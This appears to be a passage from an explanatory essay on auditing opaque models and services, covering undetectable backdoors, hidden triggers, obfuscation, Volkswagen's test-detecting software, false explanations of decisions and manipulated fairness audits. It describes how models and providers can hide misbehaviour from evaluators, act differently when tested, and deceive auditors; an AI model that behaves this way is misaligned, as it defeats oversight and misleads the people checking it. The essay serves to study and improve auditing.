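Two cars can illustrate the reasoning, one that handles snow and one that always fails in it. For the driver who meets snow on half of all trips, the true risks are 0 and 0.5. There is a 37% chance that 10,000 tests include no snow. If they include none, the evaluator has to give both cars the same estimate, and its errors for the two cars average at least 0.25 because they add up to at least 0.5. Multiplying by 37% gives an expected error of at least about 0.09 for one or both cars. Srivastava's version of the argument gives a bound half as large, 0.046.

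The bound multiplies the simple formula by the harm in use. This converts the chance of missing a behaviour into an error in the estimated risk, but it doesn't change how many tests it takes to find the behaviour.

An evaluator might hope to do better by choosing each query in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava's second result concerns models whose triggers are scattered over all possible inputs by a random function. Every new query then has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, whatever the evaluator has learned so far, and $m$ queries find one with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. The error is at least

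$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This result is much weaker. Random scattering makes triggers as rare in use as in tests, so $\delta$ no longer appears in the bound. With one trigger in 10,000 inputs, 1,000 queries and the maximum loss, the guaranteed error is about 0.00002. An evaluator who declared the model safe without testing it would be wrong by only 0.0001. With 10,000 or more queries, the bound is zero or negative.

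Ordinary failures cluster among similar inputs, so an evaluator who sees a failure in one snowy scene can test more of them. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds describe worst cases and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers common in use but out of an evaluator's reach, whatever queries the evaluator chooses. Every input comes with a tag, and the model misbehaves only if the tag matches the input. The people who deploy the model hold a secret that lets them produce matching tags, so every input in use is a trigger. An evaluator without the secret would have to guess a different tag for each input. The proof assumes that the evaluator can't run the model's tag-checking calculation, since anyone who could would be able to produce a matching pair. An evaluator who had the model's code could therefore defeat this construction.

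### Failures the evaluator can't recognise

All these calculations assume that the evaluator recognises a failure when it occurs. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) examines what happens when the evaluator may not. It describes the evaluator and the model each by a partition, a division of all inputs into groups whose members the evaluator or model can't tell apart.

In his example, the inputs are worked solutions to problems. The reasoning in each is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 kinds of solution. A judge who reads only the final answer can distinguish ten groups. The judge sends the model a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to the judge. Mahran calls this an echo test, and compares four models:

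| What the model reads | Result |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | can pass |
| Answer only | can pass |
| Answer only, but mistakes 8 for 3 | fails |
| Reasoning and answer, but mistakes 8 for 3 | fails |

The last two fail because they have to give the same reply to two solutions that differ only in whether they end in 3 or 8, and one reply can't end in both digits. The first two can give identical replies by always returning a valid solution with the right final digit. A pass therefore shows that a model makes every distinction the judge makes, but not whether it makes any others.

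Mahran proves that no other test this judge can grade would show more about what a model can distinguish. He concludes that behavioural tests can't show that a model lacks an ability unless one assumes that the model would use the ability if it had it. A model with the ability could give exactly the same answers as one without it, which would make the two functionally equivalent.

Mahran notes the familiar point that tests can reveal an ability but not its absence. His more useful point is that if the judge can't see flawed reasoning, no test will reveal it, and the chance that $m$ tests all miss it is $(1-0)^m = 1$ for any $m$. Using harder problems or more of them doesn't help, but adding a second judge who reads only the reasoning does. Together the two judges can distinguish all 20 kinds of solution, and a model that always replies with valid reasoning now fails whenever the original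 was flawed. The judges still can't tell whether the model failed to detect the flaw or detected it and ignored it.

The account doesn't estimate how many tests an evaluator needs to find a pair of inputs that the model confuses. It also simplifies by treating each pair as either perfectly distinguishable or indistinguishable. A program that copies its input passes every echo test without being able to solve any problems, so a pass is evidence of what a model can distinguish but not of competence.

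### Does the code reveal more than queries?

Anyone who has a program's code can run it on any input, so the code reveals at least as much as queries do. A company that sells software might want the code to reveal nothing more. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is hard to understand. In the ideal case, the rewritten program is a "virtual black box", which means that someone with the code can efficiently work out only what they could also efficiently work out from queries.

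No obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, give the full version of a proof that they first presented in 2001. It begins with two programs, C and D, that contain the same two secret numbers, $a$ and $b$. Suppose each number has 40 digits:

$$C(x)=\begin{cases} b & \text{if } x=a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad D(P)=\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(a)=b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

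The input to D is the code of another program, $P$. D runs $P$ on $a$ and checks whether the result is $b$. D stops the run after a fixed number of steps, because $P$ might run forever.

An investigator who can only send queries will almost certainly see only zeros. They have to guess $a$ to get a nonzero answer from C, and write a program that returns $b$ on input $a$ to get a 1 from D. A trillion guesses at a 40-digit number have about a $10^{-28}$ chance of success. The investigator therefore can't tell C apart from a program Z that returns 0 on every input.

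An investigator who has the code can tell C from Z in one step, by giving the program's code to D as input. D returns 1 if the program is C and 0 if it is Z. Obfuscating both programs makes no difference, because the rewritten C must still return $b$ on $a$, and the rewritten D must still run whatever program it receives. The investigator only needs to use one program as input to another, which is impossible with a black box, and doesn't have to understand either program or discover the secret numbers.

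Barak and colleagues then combine the two programs into one and extend the proof to circuits, which consist of a fixed number of logical operations. This extension assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. The conclusion about efficient obfuscators does not depend on this assumption, because an efficient obfuscator could be used to build a one-way function.

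The final result is stronger than the example with C and D. Barak and colleagues construct a family of circuits whose original code anyone can quickly reconstruct from any equivalent circuit. With queries alone, no efficient method can predict even one particular bit of that code noticeably better than chance. The result would hold even if the obfuscator had unlimited time to rewrite the circuits.

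These circuits are contrived, as Barak and colleagues say, and the code of other programs may add nothing to what queries reveal, as with the logistic regression that a copier could solve with three queries. More generally, if a learner can efficiently identify every program in a class from queries, the program it produces is a perfect obfuscation of the original. The proof rules out a general method that guarantees code will reveal nothing beyond what queries reveal, but it doesn't prevent programmers from making code very hard to read in practice.

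### A Rice's theorem for circuits

Rice's theorem concerns what an algorithm with unlimited time can decide about a program's function from its code. A circuit always finishes and has finitely many possible inputs, so an algorithm with enough time can settle any question about the circuit's function by trying them all. A version of the theorem for circuits therefore has to be about what an algorithm can decide quickly.

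The most direct version, that no algorithm can quickly decide any interesting property of a circuit's function, is false. Whether a circuit returns 0 on input 0 is such a property, and running the circuit once decides it. But this takes only a single query, not the code, so Barak and colleagues conjecture instead that if an efficient algorithm can decide a property of a circuit's function from the code, an efficient algorithm can also decide it from queries and the circuit's size. If the conjecture is true, reading a circuit's code never turns a slow answer into a fast one on such questions.

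Barak and colleagues could not settle this conjecture, but they disproved a broader one, assuming that one-way functions exist. The broader conjecture also covers algorithms that have to be right only about circuits from some chosen collection and may answer anything about the rest. The counterexample is the collection of their unobfuscatable circuits and all equivalent circuits. An efficient algorithm can find the secret bit from the code of any circuit in this collection, but no efficient algorithm can find it from queries. This doesn't refute the original conjecture, which covers only algorithms that are right about every circuit.

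Proving the original conjecture would be very hard, because it would also prove that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, which is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Such a method could tell from a circuit's code whether the circuit ever returns 1. Queries can't efficiently distinguish a circuit that returns 1 on a single randomly chosen input from one that always returns 0. So if a fast method existed, the code would reveal something that queries can't efficiently find, and the conjecture would be false.

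### Backdoors that the weights don't reveal

Anyone with the code can find the secret in the circuits that Barak and colleagues constructed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some machine-learning models can contain a secret that someone with the code can't find. When a customer has someone else train a classifier, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that lets the trainer change the classifier's answer to an input by altering the input slightly.

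By "undetectable", Goldwasser and colleagues mean that no efficient procedure can tell a model with the backdoor from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. They prove two versions of this, both of which rely on standard cryptographic assumptions:

- If the customer can only send queries, a dishonest trainer can put an undetectable backdoor into any model.
- If the customer also has the architecture, the weights and the training data, a dishonest trainer can still do so with certain training algorithms. The trainer can even use the algorithm and data that the customer prescribed, and tamper only with the random numbers used in training.

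The first version makes the simple formula useless against such a trainer. The inputs that activate the backdoor are so rare among those a tester could find that no feasible number of tests would reveal one. This version applies to every kind of model, while the second covers only algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second version a proof of concept, and it doesn't establish that someone could hide a backdoor equally well in the weights of a large language model.

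Both results assume that the auditor has limited computing time. An auditor with unlimited time could break the cryptography, so the problem is intractable rather than undecidable. If a customer supplied the random numbers and could repeat the training exactly, they could detect tampering with those numbers because the repeated run would produce a different model. This check requires access to the training process, which the finished weights don't provide.

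Attackers can also plant backdoors by adding altered examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that these backdoors lack cryptographic protection. It cites later work by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without first detecting them, which would suit a customer who wants a safe model and doesn't need to know whether the trainer cheated.

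### The case for white-box audits

Together, these proofs show that code can reveal much more than queries, or nothing more, depending on who wrote the program and why. Casper and colleagues argue on practical grounds that outside auditors of AI systems should have white-box access, which lets them search for failures with gradients, study a model's internal workings and train it further to see what it can do. Gradients alone can save a great many queries, as the comparison of DeepFool with the Boundary Attack showed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, which would help them decide what to test.

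Further training can also reveal things about a model that queries can't. If a model exactly imitates a weaker one, no query will show the difference. But Mahran points out that an auditor who changes the weights is then testing a different model, which may not imitate the weaker one. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026), auditors limited to black-box methods rarely detected a behaviour that a model had been trained to hide.

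Srivastava also offers a calculation in favour of white-box access, but it is less convincing because it shows the value of realistic inputs more than that of seeing inside the model. The evaluator in the calculation uses a probe, a program that reads a model's internal values and guesses whether a trigger is present. If the probe is right 90% of the time, the formula requires about 62,000 inputs from tests and as many from real use to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But an evaluator with inputs from real use could get the same precision and confidence without the probe, by running the model on 738 of them and averaging the loss.

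The formula isn't reliable either, because its correction for the probe's mistakes doesn't always work. For example, if 10% of the inputs examined by the same probe are triggers, and only triggers cause losses, the corrected estimate of the loss on triggers is 56% of the true value.

### Secrecy, cost and the limits of interpretability

A developer may refuse white-box access for fear that the weights will leak, since anyone who copies them has the product. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their analyses on a model that stays on the developer's computers, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, with legal penalties for leaks.

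Under these arrangements, the auditor depends on the developer to provide the model. An auditor who examines weights on the developer's computers must still query the public service to check that customers get the same model, so white-box access adds to black-box testing but doesn't replace it.

White-box audits also tend to cost more. Someone with an account and a list of prompts can run a black-box test very cheaply, as Gao and colleagues did with Llama services. Analysing a large model's weights takes specialists and hardware that can run the model. The difference in cost is largest when the auditor wants to understand how the model works, and smaller when the auditor is searching for inputs that cause failures, since gradients can save millions of queries.

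Access to the weights has so far helped least with understanding a model. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the features it represents and the steps that connect them. By mid-2024, researchers could extract such features from models with billions of parameters. But in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it is still unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the important failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They also list false confidence, based on a partial or mistaken explanation, among the risks of using these methods for safety.

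Researchers often train a probe to read some piece of information from a network's internal values. Barez and colleagues caution them to consider what they can conclude from finding that information there. For example, a probe might recover applicants' ages from inside a loan model whose decisions don't depend on age.

A probe that finds nothing is inconclusive for a different reason. Mahran shows that a model may treat two internal states differently even when a probe gives the same reading for both. For instance, a probe that measures only how strongly a group of units responds cannot distinguish two patterns of equal strength, even if the model approves a loan after one and refuses it after the other.

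## Observing services whose operator may answer strategically

Few operators let journalists, academics or customers see their code, so these outsiders study a service by using it. The Tow Center's *Reverse Engineering*, written for journalists, distinguishes services where an investigator can choose the inputs from those where only the outputs are visible. In one of its examples, journalists used a records request to obtain the rankings produced by an American system for ranking teachers, but not the data behind them. In such cases, investigators also have to rely on interviews and documents.

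### Paired tests and noise

An investigator who controls the inputs can run a paired test by sending two inputs that differ in only one attribute. For example, the investigator might send a lender two applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex.

A single pair is convincing only if the service always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose an employer replies to 30% of applications, roughly at random. Even without discrimination, about 42% of pairs will get a reply to only one of the two applications. The auditor therefore sends many pairs and counts how many favour each applicant. If 42 pairs out of 100 differ and there is no discrimination, about 21 should favour the man and 21 the woman. If 32 favour the man and 10 the woman, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven in only about 1 in 1,000 audits.

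Online services also personalise their answers using a customer's location, device or history, and they change over time. To measure these effects, an auditor can send the same query at the same moment from several accounts. If identical accounts get different answers, the auditor knows how much of the difference between unlike accounts could be noise.

### Forty-three Uber accounts

When demand is high, the ride-hailing company Uber multiplies its fares by a "surge" factor. It did not publish how it set this factor, so Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015), in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, opened 43 accounts and wrote a program that imitated Uber's app on each. Every five seconds, each account reported a location the researchers had chosen and received the surge factor, the estimated wait and the positions of the eight nearest cars. They covered midtown Manhattan and downtown San Francisco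 for two weeks each.

Before that, they put all 43 accounts in one place for an hour, and repeated this at other locations. Every account saw the same cars, waits and surge factors, so Uber wasn't personalising them and the answers contained no random noise. In quiet neighbourhoods the factor stayed at 1, which suggested that the 43 accounts weren't pushing prices up. To find out how many cars the method would miss, the researchers tried it on a simulation built from records of New York taxi rides, where it captured 97% of the taxis.

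Fares surged 14% of the time in Manhattan and 57% of the time in San Francisco. The factor changed every five minutes. The researchers mapped Uber's pricing areas in each city by looking for neighbouring locations whose factors always changed together. Around Times Square, a customer could have got a lower price 10 to 20% of the time by walking into the next area. The factor tended to rise when few cars were free and waits were long, but the researchers couldn't reconstruct the formula. Their best forecasts explained only 57% of the variation, and they suspected that Uber used data they couldn't see.

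Surges had nearly always lasted for a multiple of five minutes, but in April 2015 the pattern changed, and 40% of them lasted less than one minute. The team's 43 accounts showed that about 90% of these brief changes reached only one account, which received the factor from the previous five minutes. With a single account, they might have concluded that Uber had started to update its prices faster. They told Uber, and its engineers traced the changes to a bug that sent out-of-date prices to random customers.

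Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Uber could have recognised their accounts and sent them false data. They thought Uber was more likely to have banned the accounts, which is reasonable, but they couldn't use those same accounts to check. Most other researchers can't check the data either, because Uber's terms of service did not allow Chen and colleagues to publish it.

Researchers now use simulated accounts on a larger scale. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran 323 experiments with accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. Each account first watched videos that favoured one party, and the researchers then recorded what TikTok recommended. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations in line with their party than accounts that started with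 Democratic ones. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side. Differences in the videos' popularity, such as likes and views, didn't explain the gap. The gap doesn't establish that anyone at TikTok intended it, since a recommendation system can pick up such a pattern from its users' behaviour.

### Facebook's explanations of its ads

Some services explain their own decisions. Facebook, for example, added a "Why am I seeing this ad?" button to its ads. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, tested the explanations by becoming advertisers. Volunteers installed a browser extension that collected the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations for them. The researchers then aimed ads at these volunteers and compared each explanation with the targeting they had actually chosen. According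 to Quartz, they ran 135 campaigns.

According to the summary of the results in *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media* (2018), each explanation named only one of the attributes that the advertiser had chosen, apparently always the most common one. The Herald's *Facebook’s ‘transparency’ efforts hide key reasons for showing ads* describes an ad aimed at people on a list of email addresses who were interested in both "Photography" and "Facebook". Facebook told them only about the interest in Facebook. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding a very common one. The explanations also gave location as a possible reason when the researchers had not specified one.

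Facebook replied that every ad must pass a review before it appears, and that it tries to catch malicious advertisers then. The review may reduce the harm, but it doesn't make the explanations more accurate. The same experiment would be harder to interpret now, because Facebook's algorithms do more of the targeting and even the advertiser doesn't fully know why someone sees an ad.

### Volkswagen's test-detecting cars

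A company can build a product that detects when it is being tested. A new model of car could go on sale in the United States only if its exhaust met legal limits in a laboratory test, in which the car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software checked for signs of this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

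In 2013 a team from West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both cars met the limit when tested on rollers in the laboratory. Regulators investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat the tests.

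More tests on the rollers would not have helped, because the cars' emissions were low every time. The road tests worked because the software could not distinguish them from ordinary driving. Moritz Contag and colleagues later analysed the software and found that it detected official tests by comparing the distance covered and the time elapsed with the test schedules.

Auditors of online services can make their queries look like ordinary use, as Zhu and colleagues did when they tested language-model services.

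### The bouncer problem

An operator can also give customers a false reason for a real decision, which doesn't require recognising an auditor. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them a different reason.

A classifier's inputs can be divided into legitimate features, which the operator is willing to mention, and discriminatory features, which it wants to hide, often because the law forbids their use. A classifier is legitimate if changing only the discriminatory features never changes its decision. A customer sends an input and receives a decision with an explanation. The customer can check whether the explanation describes their own case and fits the decision, but not whether the operator applies the same rule to other people.

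To deceive the customer, the operator makes the real decision, then invents a legitimate classifier that would have decided this one case the same way, and explains that classifier instead. Such a classifier always exists. Half of all legitimate classifiers meet this requirement, because each has an opposite that gives the other answer on every input, and exactly one of the two agrees with the real decision. So nobody can detect the deception from a single explanation.

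In one of Le Merrer and Trédan's examples, a club admits people in disguise only if they are under 60. The bouncer tells a disguised 62-year-old that the club doesn't admit people in disguise, but tells a disguised 49-year-old that it does. Neither guest can detect the lie alone, but they can by comparing explanations.

Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an incoherent pair if their legitimate features are the same but the decisions differ. Every classifier that uses a discriminatory feature has at least one such pair. If it had none, inputs with the same legitimate features would always get the same decision, so the decision would depend only on those features.

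A legitimate classifier can't have an incoherent pair, so finding one proves that the service uses a discriminatory feature. An investigator who finds none can't rule out such a feature without having tried every input.

The proof assumes that the classifier is fixed and always gives the same answer to the same input. If the service is noisy, or the operator updates it between two queries, an incoherent pair can appear by accident. The definition also misses indirect discrimination. Suppose a lender ignores ethnicity but relies on postcodes that largely reveal it. If postcode counts as a legitimate feature, the lender's decisions contain no incoherent pairs.

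### How many pairs an investigator needs

To measure how hard incoherent pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to classify bank customers as good or bad risks, using German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 customers with 24 features each. They treated four features as discriminatory: age, employment, foreign status, and a combination of sex and marital status. They then took 50 customers the networks had not seen in training, replaced each customer's discriminatory features with those of each of the other 49, and checked whether the decision changed. When they changed all four features at once, 4.25% of the pairs were incoherent.

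If the pairs are independent, the formula for random tests, $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, applies again, with $\varepsilon$ as the share of incoherent pairs. This table gives the number of pairs that leaves at most a 1% or 0.1% chance of missing them all:

| Feature changed | Incoherent pairs | Pairs for 99% confidence | Pairs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
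| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Foreign status | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

Le Merrer and Trédan give the numbers in the last column but wrongly describe them as the requirement for 99% confidence. They also swap the numbers for age and employment. The 2020 journal version has the same errors. The correct figure for all four features at 99% confidence is 107 pairs, not 160.

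Even 107 is only a rough guide, because 4.25% is an average over 30 networks that differed widely. For a network with a rate of 1%, the investigator would need more than four times as many.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated customer has little hope of detecting the deception. This is fair, since few people can apply for a loan a hundred times, and an operator can block anyone who tries. But an organisation that can send queries automatically could easily submit a hundred pairs.

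Strong discrimination is easier to find, as long as the service accepts a reasonable share of people. Suppose a lender accepts 50% of applications from men, and would accept 40% of the same applications if they came from women. If it never prefers the woman, 10% of the pairs are incoherent, and 44 pairs are enough for 99% confidence. If the rates are 5% and 4%, the ratio is the same, but only 1% of the pairs are incoherent.

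### Manipulated audits

Le Merrer and Trédan's proof applies to the classifier that decides real cases. An operator who recognises an auditor can use a different classifier for the auditor's queries.

A provider may only have to change a few answers to pass a fairness audit. Many of these audits compare how often two groups receive a favourable decision, and fail the service if the gap exceeds a limit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that the minimum number of answers a provider must change grows in proportion to the unfairness it has to hide and to the size of the smaller group. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 applications, the gap is 20 percentage points and the limit is 5. With 500 people in each group, the provider has to change 75 answers. If one group has only 100 people, changing 15 answers is enough, because each one moves the smaller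 group's rate by one percentage point.

One defence is to include canaries, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. If the provider can't tell which queries are canaries and changes 75 of the 1,000 answers, 50 canaries have a 98% chance of exposing at least one change. If it changes only 15, the chance is 54%. The auditor needs to get the true answers from a source the provider can't influence, such as decision letters sent to real customers.

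*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) detects manipulated answers by comparing them with what the auditor expects of an honest model. An auditor with data similar to the provider's can estimate which sets of answers are plausible. The provider's best strategy is to change as few answers as possible while still passing the audit. The auditor detects the manipulation if even these changes make the answers implausible, but the provider can pass undetected if the auditor's expectations are vague.

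A provider that supplies its own records can cheat without changing any answers. A bank that approves 60% of men and 40% of women could appear fair by handing over a sample of genuine records with extra rejected men and approved women. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how to construct such samples so that they still resemble the full data, and which statistical tests can detect them.

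Auditors can also hide which answers they will use. Private information retrieval, a cryptographic method, lets someone fetch entries from a database without its operator learning which ones. The operator then has to prepare answers to a much larger set of queries, and can't concentrate its changes on the few the auditor will use.

All these defences assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers one who secretly works with the provider. Its method checks each auditor's new reports against that auditor's earlier ones. An honest auditor who keeps sampling from the same set of queries should get results that vary only by chance. The method doesn't compare auditors with one another, so it doesn't penalise an honest auditor whose queries are unusual.

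### Pooling real decisions

Customers can avoid the problem of recognition by sharing decisions they have already received, since the operator made those decisions without knowing that anyone would compare them. Le Merrer and Trédan recommend this kind of collaboration.

Comparing real customers' results is harder than sending pairs. In the German Credit dataset, two customers would have to match on all 20 legitimate features to form an exact pair, which will rarely happen by chance. Investigators would usually have to compare customers who are only similar, and a difference in their results could come from a legitimate feature. Customers would also have to share private information, such as their savings, so Le Merrer and Trédan stress the need for anonymity.

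### Proving which model ran

Cryptography can make it harder for a provider to use one model for auditors and another for customers. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights that binds the provider to those weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed model produced this answer from this input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. If auditors and customers check their proofs against the same commitment, they know that the same model served them all.

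In 2019 Le Merrer and Trédan knew of no such method for explanations. Researchers have since developed cryptographic proofs that a model meets a fairness standard, but producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, which makes the method hard to apply to large models.

These proofs would not have exposed Volkswagen, because its cars ran the same software during tests and on the road, and that software included the rule for recognising a test. A committed model can likewise contain a rule for recognising auditors. The proofs also don't show that the operator gave the model the applicant's real data or followed the model's answer.

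### Legal access

Regulators can order an operator to cooperate. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission demand documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If this isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and request access to it through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

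The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information the same month. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. Some requests were about security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

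A reply to such a request is still the operator's own account, like the bouncer's explanation, although a provider that gives false information risks a fine. An evaluation would let the Commission check the account against the model, but evaluations require specialists. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36.

These powers also don't cover most of the lenders and employers that paired tests examine. The Act classes AI systems for credit scoring and recruitment as high-risk. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. National authorities, rather than the AI Office, will enforce most of these rules.

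The AI Office also has a whistleblower channel, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. Engineers, contractors and others who work with a provider can report problems and answer follow-up questions anonymously. An engineer who knows that a model detects auditors could tell the AI Office how it does so.
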